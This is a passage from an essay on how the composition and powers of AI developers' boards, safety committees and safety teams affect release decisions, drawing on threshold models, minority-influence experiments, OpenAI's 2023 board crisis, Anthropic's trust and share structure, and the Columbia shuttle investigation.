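| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 3 |

One committed director can win over the whole board if the colleagues have the right spread of thresholds, or a bare majority if three of them are easy to persuade. Three committed directors persuade no one if each of the others waits for a fourth. The critical number therefore depends on the colleagues' individual thresholds and can't be inferred from the average. A board with thresholds 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 is on average more willing to delay than one with thresholds from 0 to 6, but it ends with two supporters, while the other ends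 with seven.

Thresholds also depend on the case. A director weighs the consequences of opposing the chief executive against the danger of the model, so a frightening test result should make everyone easier to persuade. If it lowered every threshold above zero by one, the original board would have thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and all seven directors would back the delay, so the test result would have as much effect as a new appointment.

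Real people don't follow thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people sometimes act a little too early or too late, small gaps in the thresholds mattered less. On the original board, if either director with threshold 2 spoke up with one supporter instead of two, the other five would follow. But these deviations had much stronger effects in larger groups, so the exact mix of members should still matter a good deal on a small board.

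The model also depends on directors learning one another's positions before they commit themselves. If the chair calls a simultaneous vote without discussion, support can't spread. When it does spread, it can go in either direction, since a director who is keen to release an AI model can win over hesitant colleagues in the same way. Outsiders can't measure the thresholds of directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the model is more useful for explaining how a board might change its position than for predicting when it will.

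### Committed minorities in experiments

Granovetter didn't test his model, but Centola, Becker and colleagues tested a related one in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and placed them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random, anonymous pairs. Both saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

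The researchers then had confederates in each group type the same new name every time. In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of the members, the new name failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using it at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, it spread to most of the other players, and to all of them at 31%. In one pair of trials, the name failed in one group and spread in another that had just one more confederate.

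Although a player who keeps the old name will still match three partners out of four, a quarter was enough because players could see only their own encounters. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, each player picks the name that was most common in their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a player will by chance meet it in at least seven of those 12 encounters about 1.4% of the time. Some players therefore switch, which makes others more likely to switch.

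The tipping point depends on these conditions. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, a minority had to make up somewhat more than 10% of the group if people remembered only four encounters, and about 40% if they remembered 100. If people liked the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% was enough. Centola and colleagues stressed that they did not expect 25% to be universal.

A board's decision on a contested release is very different from this game. The players had no reason to care which name won and didn't know who the dissenters were. Directors may have money, reputations and firm beliefs at stake, and they know which colleague keeps objecting. The minority in the experiment also had dozens of rounds, whereas a board may discuss a particular model only once or twice. The result fits the everyday habits of a safety team better. If a quarter of the reviewers always insisted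 on repeating an inconclusive test, the rest might come to treat that as normal.

Like effective dissenters, though, the confederates never wavered. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought this consistency was the main source of a minority's influence. In 1969 he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were confederates who called the slides green. When the confederates said "green" every time, the other four gave that answer in about 8% of cases. When the confederates said it only two-thirds of the time, the figure was about 1%. Moscovici proposed that a minority that holds firm under pressure makes others wonder whether it has noticed something they missed.

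Consistency clearly helped, but the effect was small even though the minority made up a third of the group. Boards also need a different sort of consistency. If a director objects to every model, her votes are consistent, but her colleagues learn nothing from them about the model under review. She would probably be more persuasive if she applied the same standard each time and sometimes voted to release.

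### Whether individuals matter more than numbers

Childs and Krook (2009), in *Analysing Women's Substantive Representation*, reviewed more than 20 years of research on women in politics and rejected the search for a tipping point. They proposed studying *critical actors* instead, the people who start or drive a change, alone or with others. A critical actor need not belong to the group that benefits. On the board of an AI developer, this might be a lawyer who reads the safety report closely and refuses to approve it.

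They also listed ways larger numbers can fail to help. The majority may react with hostility. A few members may be more effective than many, because they can specialise without seeming to threaten anyone. One of Dahlerup's interviewees, a Swedish councillor, said she had done better as the only woman on the council, when the men deferred to her on women's issues and gave her the committee seats she wanted, than after a second woman joined who disagreed with her. And as a minority grows, its members may pursue other interests because they assume that someone else will speak for the group, so three safety experts on a board could each leave an awkward question to the other two.

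The best reply is that critical actors need protection, which greater numbers can provide. Grey studied debates on child care, pay equity and parental leave in New Zealand's parliament from 1970 to 2005. Once women made up more than 15% of Labour's MPs, they often spoke of a team spirit, and Grey thought their numbers and shared beliefs had created a "safe space" where they could speak as women. The directors whom Kramer and colleagues interviewed described something similar on boards with only two women.

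But the protection had limits. When women held about 30% of the seats in New Zealand's parliament, hostile remarks about feminism became more common, and from 2000 women claimed less often to be acting for women. Many of the policies that favoured women passed almost 20 years after women had reached 15% of the seats. An AI developer that releases several models a year can't wait that long for a minority to gain influence.

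Both sides seem partly right under Granovetter's model. A critical actor has a threshold of 0, meaning she will act without any supporters, but she can't move a board where everyone else is waiting for two. But seven safety-minded directors will never delay a release if each would back a delay only after one other person did, because nobody goes first.

### Whether the numbers apply to AI developers

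A threshold of three directors is roughly equivalent to a threshold of 30% only on boards of about ten, and the bodies that matter at AI developers are smaller. Safety researchers hold two of the five seats on OpenAI's SSC, or 40%, which meets the 30% threshold but not the threshold of three. A third researcher would give them a majority, so they would no longer need a critical mass to win a vote.

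Dario Amodei is the only safety researcher among Anthropic's six directors, so safety researchers make up 17% of the board. That is just above Kanter's limit of about 15%, below which members of a minority count as tokens. It is below the 20% limit that Joecks and colleagues attribute to her and the 35% limit that Schwartz-Ziv gives in *Gender and Board Activeness*. But these limits don't account for how much power a member has, and Amodei, as chief executive, is probably the director least likely to have his views ignored.

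Neither number can be applied to AI developers' boards. The studies behind them are about women, and colleagues treat women differently from safety-focused directors. The studies also measure mood, strategy, innovation or profit instead of decisions to hold something back. The 25% figure comes from Centola's experiment, in which participants played a naming game.

The case is stronger for a more modest claim, that a second like-minded member often adds more than one vote. Asch's subjects resisted the majority far better when they had one ally, women directors reported that a second woman helped them get a hearing, and in the threshold model one more supporter can start a chain of others. But this is an inference from other settings, and the effect depends on who else is on the board. In the example with seven directors, the company could have got the same unanimous delay by replacing a director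 who waits for two supporters with someone who waits for one, even if the new director had never worked on AI safety.

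## Seats, votes and the power to stop a release

The third premise is that the body on which safety-focused members sit can bind the company. If a director persuades her colleagues about a release, the company must still carry out their decision for it to have any effect. Whether it does depends partly on voting rules and partly on what executives, staff and investors can do if they dislike the decision.

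### When one vote decides

A vote is *pivotal* if changing it would change the outcome, given how the others vote. Suppose seven directors decide by majority whether to delay a model, so a delay needs four votes. A director's vote is pivotal only if the other six split three to three. If they split five to one, for example, the outcome is the same however she votes.

Now suppose that each ordinary director favours a delay with probability 0.3 and each safety-focused director with probability 0.9, and that they make up their minds independently. These numbers are invented. With seven ordinary directors, the chance that at least four favour a delay is

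35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³ + 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.126

A safety-focused director who replaces one of them is 60 percentage points more likely to favour a delay, but her vote changes the outcome only when exactly three of the six others favour one. The chance of that is 20 × 0.3³ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.185. She therefore raises the chance of a delay by 0.6 × 0.185 ≈ 0.111, from about 13% to about 24%. The first row of results in the table repeats this calculation for up to four safety-focused directors.

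| Safety-focused directors (of seven) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of delay, independent views | 13% | 24% | 41% | 64% | 86% |
| Chance of delay, shared evidence | 25% | 32% | 41% | 56% | 84% |

Each new member adds between 11 and 23 percentage points. The second and third add more than the first because a three-three split among the others becomes more likely, but there is no sudden jump.

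Independence is a poor assumption, though, because all the directors read the same test results. The last row is based on a case where half of all models have worrying results and half have reassuring ones. Ordinary directors favour a delay with probability 0.5 when the results are worrying and 0.1 when they are reassuring, which still averages 0.3, while safety-focused directors stay at 0.9 throughout. The first two safety-focused directors together now add only 16 points to the chance of a delay, compared with 29 before. The fourth adds 28, because ordinary directors rarely support a delay when the results are reassuring, and four safety-focused directors are a majority without them.

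Counting votes can produce something like a threshold, but only at an outright majority. If two or three directors out of seven have a much larger effect than their share of the votes suggests, they must be changing how the others vote, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

### What a committee with a veto changes

The board with two safety-focused directors has a 41% chance of delaying the release. If it gives those directors two of the three seats on a committee that can halt a release by majority vote, the committee will do so with probability 0.9² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.86. Including the rare cases where the full board orders a delay that the committee voted against, the chance of a delay is 87%. Without the committee, the board would need four safety-focused directors to get about the same result.

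The gain disappears if the full board can overrule the committee by a simple majority. A halt then survives only if four of the seven directors support it, so the chance of stopping a release falls back to 41%. If overruling the committee takes five votes, the chance is 73%. A committee with one safety-focused member and two ordinary ones would halt a release only 47% of the time.

How a committee treats ties can matter just as much. In a hypothetical committee of four with one safety-focused member, the chance of halting a release is 20% if a halt takes three votes. If approval takes three votes, two objectors are enough to stop the release, and the chance rises to 61% with the same members and opinions. A company that gives a committee "the power to halt" a release has therefore promised much less than one that needs the committee's approval.

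### Formal and real authority

These calculations assume that directors know enough to have an opinion. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, drops that assumption and distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a principal (here, the board) and an agent (the chief executive) choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At least one of the projects is disastrous, so a board that knows nothing won't pick at random. It accepts the chief executive's proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough. Suppose that the board has the right to decide and learns what it needs to know with probability *E*, and that the chief executive does so with probability *e*. Then:

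- the board makes its own choice with probability *E*;
- the chief executive in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*;
- nobody knows enough, and nothing happens, with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the chief executive has real authority 72% of the time, although the board has all the formal authority. If a safety researcher joins the board and raises *E* to 0.5, the chief executive's share falls to 45%, even though nobody's voting rights have changed. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that expertise on a board matters, even when the expert has only one vote.

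Aghion and Tirole also found that an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a better-informed board may have a less diligent chief executive. Their model fits release decisions imperfectly, because a board that doesn't understand a new AI system can wait, which is usually safe. An uninformed board will automatically approve management's decisions only if waiting is expensive or embarrassing, and it is often both at a company that is racing its rivals.

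The model has another gap. The principal can always overrule the agent, and the agent then complies. At OpenAI in 2023, hardly anyone did.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked for the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped design this arrangement. At least three of the six had ties to AI safety. Sutskever was co-leading OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and McCauley advised GovAI.

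On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. All four votes were needed, because one defection would have split the board three to three.

The composition of the board seems to have made the vote possible. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. With those seats filled, the board would have had nine members, and the four votes to remove Altman would have been one short of a majority. This is unusually direct evidence that who sat on an AI developer's board affected a major decision, though the decision was about who ran the company, not about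 a release.

The decision to fire Altman lasted five days. The majority behind it split when Sutskever, one of its members, signed the letter in which staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman made some concessions to the directors. He agreed to an investigation and returned without his board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024. But he was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were off the board.

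One explanation for why a board with full formal authority lost is money. TIME attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had leverage because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire the staff if they left. Many employees may also have been loyal to Altman, or have believed that the company's collapse would harm its mission. Their letter doesn't show which motive mattered most. Signatures accumulated over a weekend and a Monday, and each one made it more awkward for the next person to refuse, much as in Granovetter's riot.

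Poor preparation is another explanation. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, but most of its supporting material came from one colleague, chief technology officer Mira Murati. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board acted on a short timetable, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond.

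The directors also barely explained the dismissal. They accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, so employees had to decide on trust whether to accept a very large loss. It is still unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the decision. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive, said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale likewise found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and attributed it to a breakdown of trust. But Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts could both be true, since directors might have no complaint about any particular model and still conclude that they could not oversee safety under that chief executive.

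If staff equity and investors decided the outcome, boards will find it even harder to dismiss a chief executive now that the companies are worth many times more. If the board's poor preparation and silence decided it, a board with good evidence, a successor and a public explanation might succeed. All of these factors probably contributed, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

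The events of 2023 are strong evidence that a board can't easily remove a popular leader, but weaker evidence that it can't hold back a model, because a two-month delay would hurt employees much less than losing their chief executive and perhaps their savings. Still, a chief executive has less reason to obey an unwelcome order from a board that is afraid to dismiss him.

### How OpenAI's safety committee gained its veto

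Six months later, in May 2024, OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members were the directors Bret Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its technical members worked for Altman.

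In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee. Kolter became the chair, and the new list of members did not include Altman or the employees who had served on the committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Altman had stepped down. The committee lost three people who led safety work and gained one outside researcher, but it also gained a say over launches and no longer included the person whose decisions it reviewed. Judged only by its number of safety specialists, it would have seemed weaker.

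At that point the committee shared its power to delay a release with the full board. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California confirms that the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so a majority of the committee doesn't have to prove that a model is "High" or "Critical" under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, which makes it harder to weaken the committee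 quietly.

Delaware's statement on the reorganisation adds that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

On paper, the SSC has a veto, but Kolter described a weaker power, telling O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a committee that never needed its veto from one that was afraid to use it, or from one whose objections executives had learned to anticipate. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could be only words on paper. He also thought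 much would depend on whether the committee could hire its own staff. Such staff would raise *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The voting rule matters here too. Under the invented probabilities used above, a committee of four with one safety researcher would halt a release 20% of the time if halting required a majority. With five members, two of them safety researchers, as on the SSC since Christiano joined, it would do so 57% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, but one appointment can easily make a large difference on such a small committee.

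It is less clear what would happen if the company resisted the committee. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but after Christiano's appointment, nine people, including Altman, sat on both boards. Only Kolter and Christiano sat on the foundation's board alone, which met Delaware's request for at least two such directors within a year with none to spare. If the foundation voted on whether to replace the company's directors for defying the SSC, nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

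One advantage of the overlap is that two boards with nearly the same members are unlikely to fight each other. The committee's five members, if they voted together, would also need only one more director for a majority on the foundation's eleven-member board. But three of the five (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) are also on the company's board and share responsibility for how the business performs. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, but he has no vote there.

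### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

During the week of Altman's dismissal, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and according to TIME, he told them it could not. Anthropic had divided the work differently from OpenAI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors and leaves them to supervise executives. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies this arrangement on the grounds that a public benefit corporation permits directors to weigh the public interest against profit, but doesn't make them answer to anyone who represents the public.

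The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major steps. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example, and suggests that the notice is meant to let the trust try to block the step through its directors.

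Anthropic rebuilt its voting structure before it sold shares to the public. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). There are now five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
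| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

General matters include electing every director the trust doesn't choose. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes generally can't affect any result.

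Dario Amodei shares control of the founders' 50.1% with the other six founders. The seven decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' special share starts to lapse once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A 450-day transition follows, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. After that, ordinary shareholders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

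### Who controls the seventh seat

Reports differ on how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust controls. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which draws on an early copy of the filing, both put the number at four. According to a more precise Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors on its own, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

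The seventh director casts the deciding vote whenever the three directors elected by the trust disagree with the three elected by shareholders, for example over whether to delay a model. The founders have had a veto over who fills that seat, but they can't fill it without the trust's nomination, so the likely result is somebody both sides find tolerable. That person could be a good judge of a close case, but probably wouldn't have a record of opposing the company. Kingston answered "kinda" when he considered whether the trust really elects a majority, which is about right.

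An empty seat favours the chief executive. loops found that under the rules in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He would therefore have decided a three-three split over a release. If that rule survived the listing, the founders lose little by rejecting one candidate after another.

This assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, and they may not. The Amodeis have a longer record of concern about AI than Hastings or Liddell, and could turn out to be more cautious. But executives who want to delay a model can do so themselves. The board's votes matter most when executives want to release a model and somebody else objects. In that case, the directors chosen by the trust could not stop the founders alone, because they have only three reliable votes out of seven.

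The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, so that committee is independent of the founders in a way the nominating committee is not. But its members usually see a risk report only after the decision, and the scaling policy does not give them the general right to halt a release that the SSC has.

### Overruling the trust

The trust's power has always had limits. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. It called these provisions a failsafe for an experiment. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation of the design from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, added that groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company for long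 enough could also enforce the trust's terms.

Critics objected that outsiders didn't know how large the supermajorities were. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The exact threshold matters because a few large investors might together reach two-thirds, while at 95% almost any dissenting group could protect the trust. In October 2026, loops reported that the trust agreement was still unpublished. He found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the agreement.

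A Harvard paper covered by Fortune (2026) in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but stressed that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The listing then changed who those investors were. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. If so, the trust's formal authority, like that of OpenAI's old board, would last only while the staff and the leadership don't unite against it. Anthropic's staff and leadership could overrule the trust by vote, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

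There is a reasonable case for an override. Trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody else could fix the problem if they became incompetent or captured by a faction. The founders also have a better claim than most shareholders to guard the company's mission, since they left OpenAI to pursue their own approach to safety and have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. But if the founders and their employees can override the trust, it protects the public only while they stay careful, which is when it is least needed. They would have the most reason to override it in the disputes where its independence mattered most.

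Trustees may also hold back to avoid provoking an override. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, described a milder version of this problem to the Associated Press. He said the trust can't direct the company's daily decisions, and if it disagrees with them it has to go through the effort of removing directors, possibly without being able to remove a majority. That process is slow and public, even if the trust objects to only one model.

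Money can constrain Anthropic's directors even though public shareholders can't outvote the founders. The Tech Portal reported that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for some weeks, but a long pause would be much harder because it would still have to pay its bills while revenue stalled. Amazon and Google have no general votes through their Class N shares, but they supply much of the company's computing power, and Microsoft's role at OpenAI in 2023 showed that a supplier can have influence without a board seat. Anthropic's employees also hold shares, so equity could play the same part there as it did in the revolt at OpenAI, whatever that part was.

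### Designing a board that can say no

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out five choices that a company faces if it wants such a board to reduce risk: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and the resources it needs. A company that chooses the members well but neglects the other four may end up with a distinguished board that it can ignore.

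Earlier ethics boards at technology companies failed in different ways. Google announced an outside AI council in 2019 and cancelled it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. In that case, the council's composition determined whether it would exist. The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, lasted longer. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had no formal authority over the product. Its members' reputations gave them some influence, but they could use it only once, by resigning.

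Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, has firmer powers. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and must follow its rulings on individual posts, but its recommendations on general policy are only advisory. Companies commonly give up control of small decisions more readily than large ones. Releasing a new flagship model is about the largest decision an AI developer makes, so a binding veto over it is valuable, and companies have good reason to resist one.

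Giving a safety committee a binding veto could also leave it with members less willing to object, unless somebody other than the executives chooses them. An executive may invite a fierce critic onto a panel that only gives advice, but will look for somebody more accommodating if the panel can stop a launch. OpenAI's arrangement only partly solves this problem, because the foundation board that appoints the committee includes Altman and eight other directors of the company. Anthropic's trustees are further from management, but the directors they choose have less direct power over a release.

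Resources, the last item on Schuett and colleagues' list, matter because members of these boards usually have other jobs, as Kolter and Narasimhan do. Without staff to repeat a test or question an engineer, they will mostly have to either accept the company's account of a model or reject it without being able to say why. OpenAI's directors did something close to the latter in 2023, when they dismissed Altman without giving their evidence.

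## Safety teams: size, position and whether warnings reach the top

The fourth premise is that evidence of danger arrives in time at the body that can act on it. Directors rarely test a model themselves, so they depend on what the company's safety staff find and on whether anyone passes it on. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* suggests that hiring more safety staff may be the wrong remedy for a board that hears too little.

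### Four properties of a safety team

Safety teams differ in their expertise and in their share of the company's staff and computing power. They also differ in how many managers stand between them and the people who make decisions, and in whether those managers are also responsible for meeting the launch date. Some teams have the right to stop work or to take a concern over a manager's head, while others can only advise.

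A safety team's size, experience, reporting line and authority can each matter without the others. A large team can run tests that a small one has to skip, even if it has no power to stop anything. One engineer who has seen a particular failure before may recognise it in a result that 50 colleagues passed over. A team that reports to the board can get even an ordinary finding heard. Without that access, a brilliant finding may get no further than a manager who has promised a launch date. An employee with the right to pause a training run can do so without first persuading anyone else.

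An invented example shows how the properties interact. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of noticing a danger, and its warning must pass through three managers, each of whom passes on 70% of what they hear. The board's chance of learning of the danger is 0.5 × 0.7³ ≈ 17%. If the company hires an equally good, independent second team, the chance that somebody notices rises to 75%, and the board's chance of hearing rises to 26%. If the company instead lets the original team bypass two managers, the board's chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

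In this example, shortening the reporting line to the board helps more than doubling the safety team. But managers also filter out false alarms, and directors who receive every engineer's concerns will probably stop reading them.

### The engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up over Texas on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that August that the foam had made a hole in the wing's front edge, which let in hot gas. It also concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

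Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The US military could have tried to photograph the wing in orbit. Investigators found that people at NASA and its contractors had asked for such pictures three times:

- Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration.
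- Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike, emailed a manager in his own engineering department.

Hale and Austin both contacted the military on 22 January. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the flight, then tried to find out who needed the pictures. She asked other managers, and none of them claimed the request. She didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team, and she had the inquiry cancelled the same day.

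Rocha had sent his request up the engineering line, outside the shuttle programme, so it looked like something engineers would find useful rather than something the flight required. His team now had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. They could do that only by showing that the damage was serious, but they needed the pictures to find out whether it was. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. He told investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

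Senior managers also heard little about the team's doubts over its analysis. The engineers had used software designed for debris hundreds of times smaller than this piece of foam, and they knew their results were uncertain. Another manager's summary of the work for Ham's team on 24 January contained little except the conclusion that the strike did not threaten the flight. The investigators thought that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the hole early enough.

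In this account, several people passed on slightly less than they knew or asked slightly fewer people than they should have, but nobody hid a known danger.

### Why NASA's safety staff didn't help

NASA safety representatives attended the meetings of the Debris Assessment Team, of the engineers supporting the flight, and of Ham's managers. The investigators described them as "present but passive". One safety contractor asked whether the analysis of the strike was good enough, was told that it was, and did not pursue it. When somebody asked the most senior safety official at headquarters about getting pictures, he deferred to the shuttle's managers.

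Adding more of the same staff would have made little difference. The safety organisation was funded by the shuttle programme, whose decisions it was supposed to question, and it couldn't carry out detailed analyses of its own. Its members could therefore attend every meeting and still lack the evidence to contradict the programme.

After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. But the office had no direct command over the safety staff who worked on the shuttle, so its link to the people who had the evidence was weak.

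The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. A programme manager could still argue that a foam strike was acceptable, but would have to convince somebody who gained nothing from an early launch.

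### What NASA did next

In 2003 NASA founded an Engineering and Safety Center whose engineers could investigate problems independently of the programmes. From late 2004 NASA's chief engineer ran a technical authority, with named specialists responsible for particular systems. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon routed the authority through NASA's regional centres. This made it less independent than the investigators had wanted, but engineers and safety officers could still raise objections outside the programme's own management.

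In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both voted against launching *Discovery* because foam might still come off part of the shuttle's external tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that if the shuttle were damaged, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue, and the two officials accepted his decision for that reason. The flight returned safely. In 2003, concerns about foam damage to *Columbia* had stopped several levels below the administrator. In 2006, the administrator heard the objections from two senior officials and had to answer them in public.

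In February 2009, after a review that lasted almost 14 hours, NASA postponed the launch of *Discovery*, as the engineers wanted. A valve had broken on an earlier flight, and they couldn't yet show that the next flight was safe. *Discovery* flew in March.

The shuttle's record doesn't show how much these changes reduced the danger. NASA flew 22 more missions and lost none, but it had lost only two of the first 113. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was (111/113)²² ≈ 68% even without the changes. Better evidence that the changes helped is that objections reached NASA's leaders, though some were heard without changing the decision.

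### How many people work on safety at AI developers

AI developers rarely publish the size of their safety staff. The available figures come from insiders and reporters, are mostly about OpenAI, and count different things.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had about 25 members when it closed in May 2024. That was under 4% of the roughly 700 people who had worked at the company six months earlier. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the company had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and that about 16 remained. These figures depend on his own judgment of who counted as safety staff. The most recent count is for a single team of seven, which promoted OpenAI's founding mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded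 its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved all seven to other jobs.

None of these figures gives the total for OpenAI today, and they can't be combined to show a trend. Anyone making a new count would also have to decide whether to include the people who block abusive customers, or a researcher who splits the week evenly between making models follow instructions and making them better at coding.

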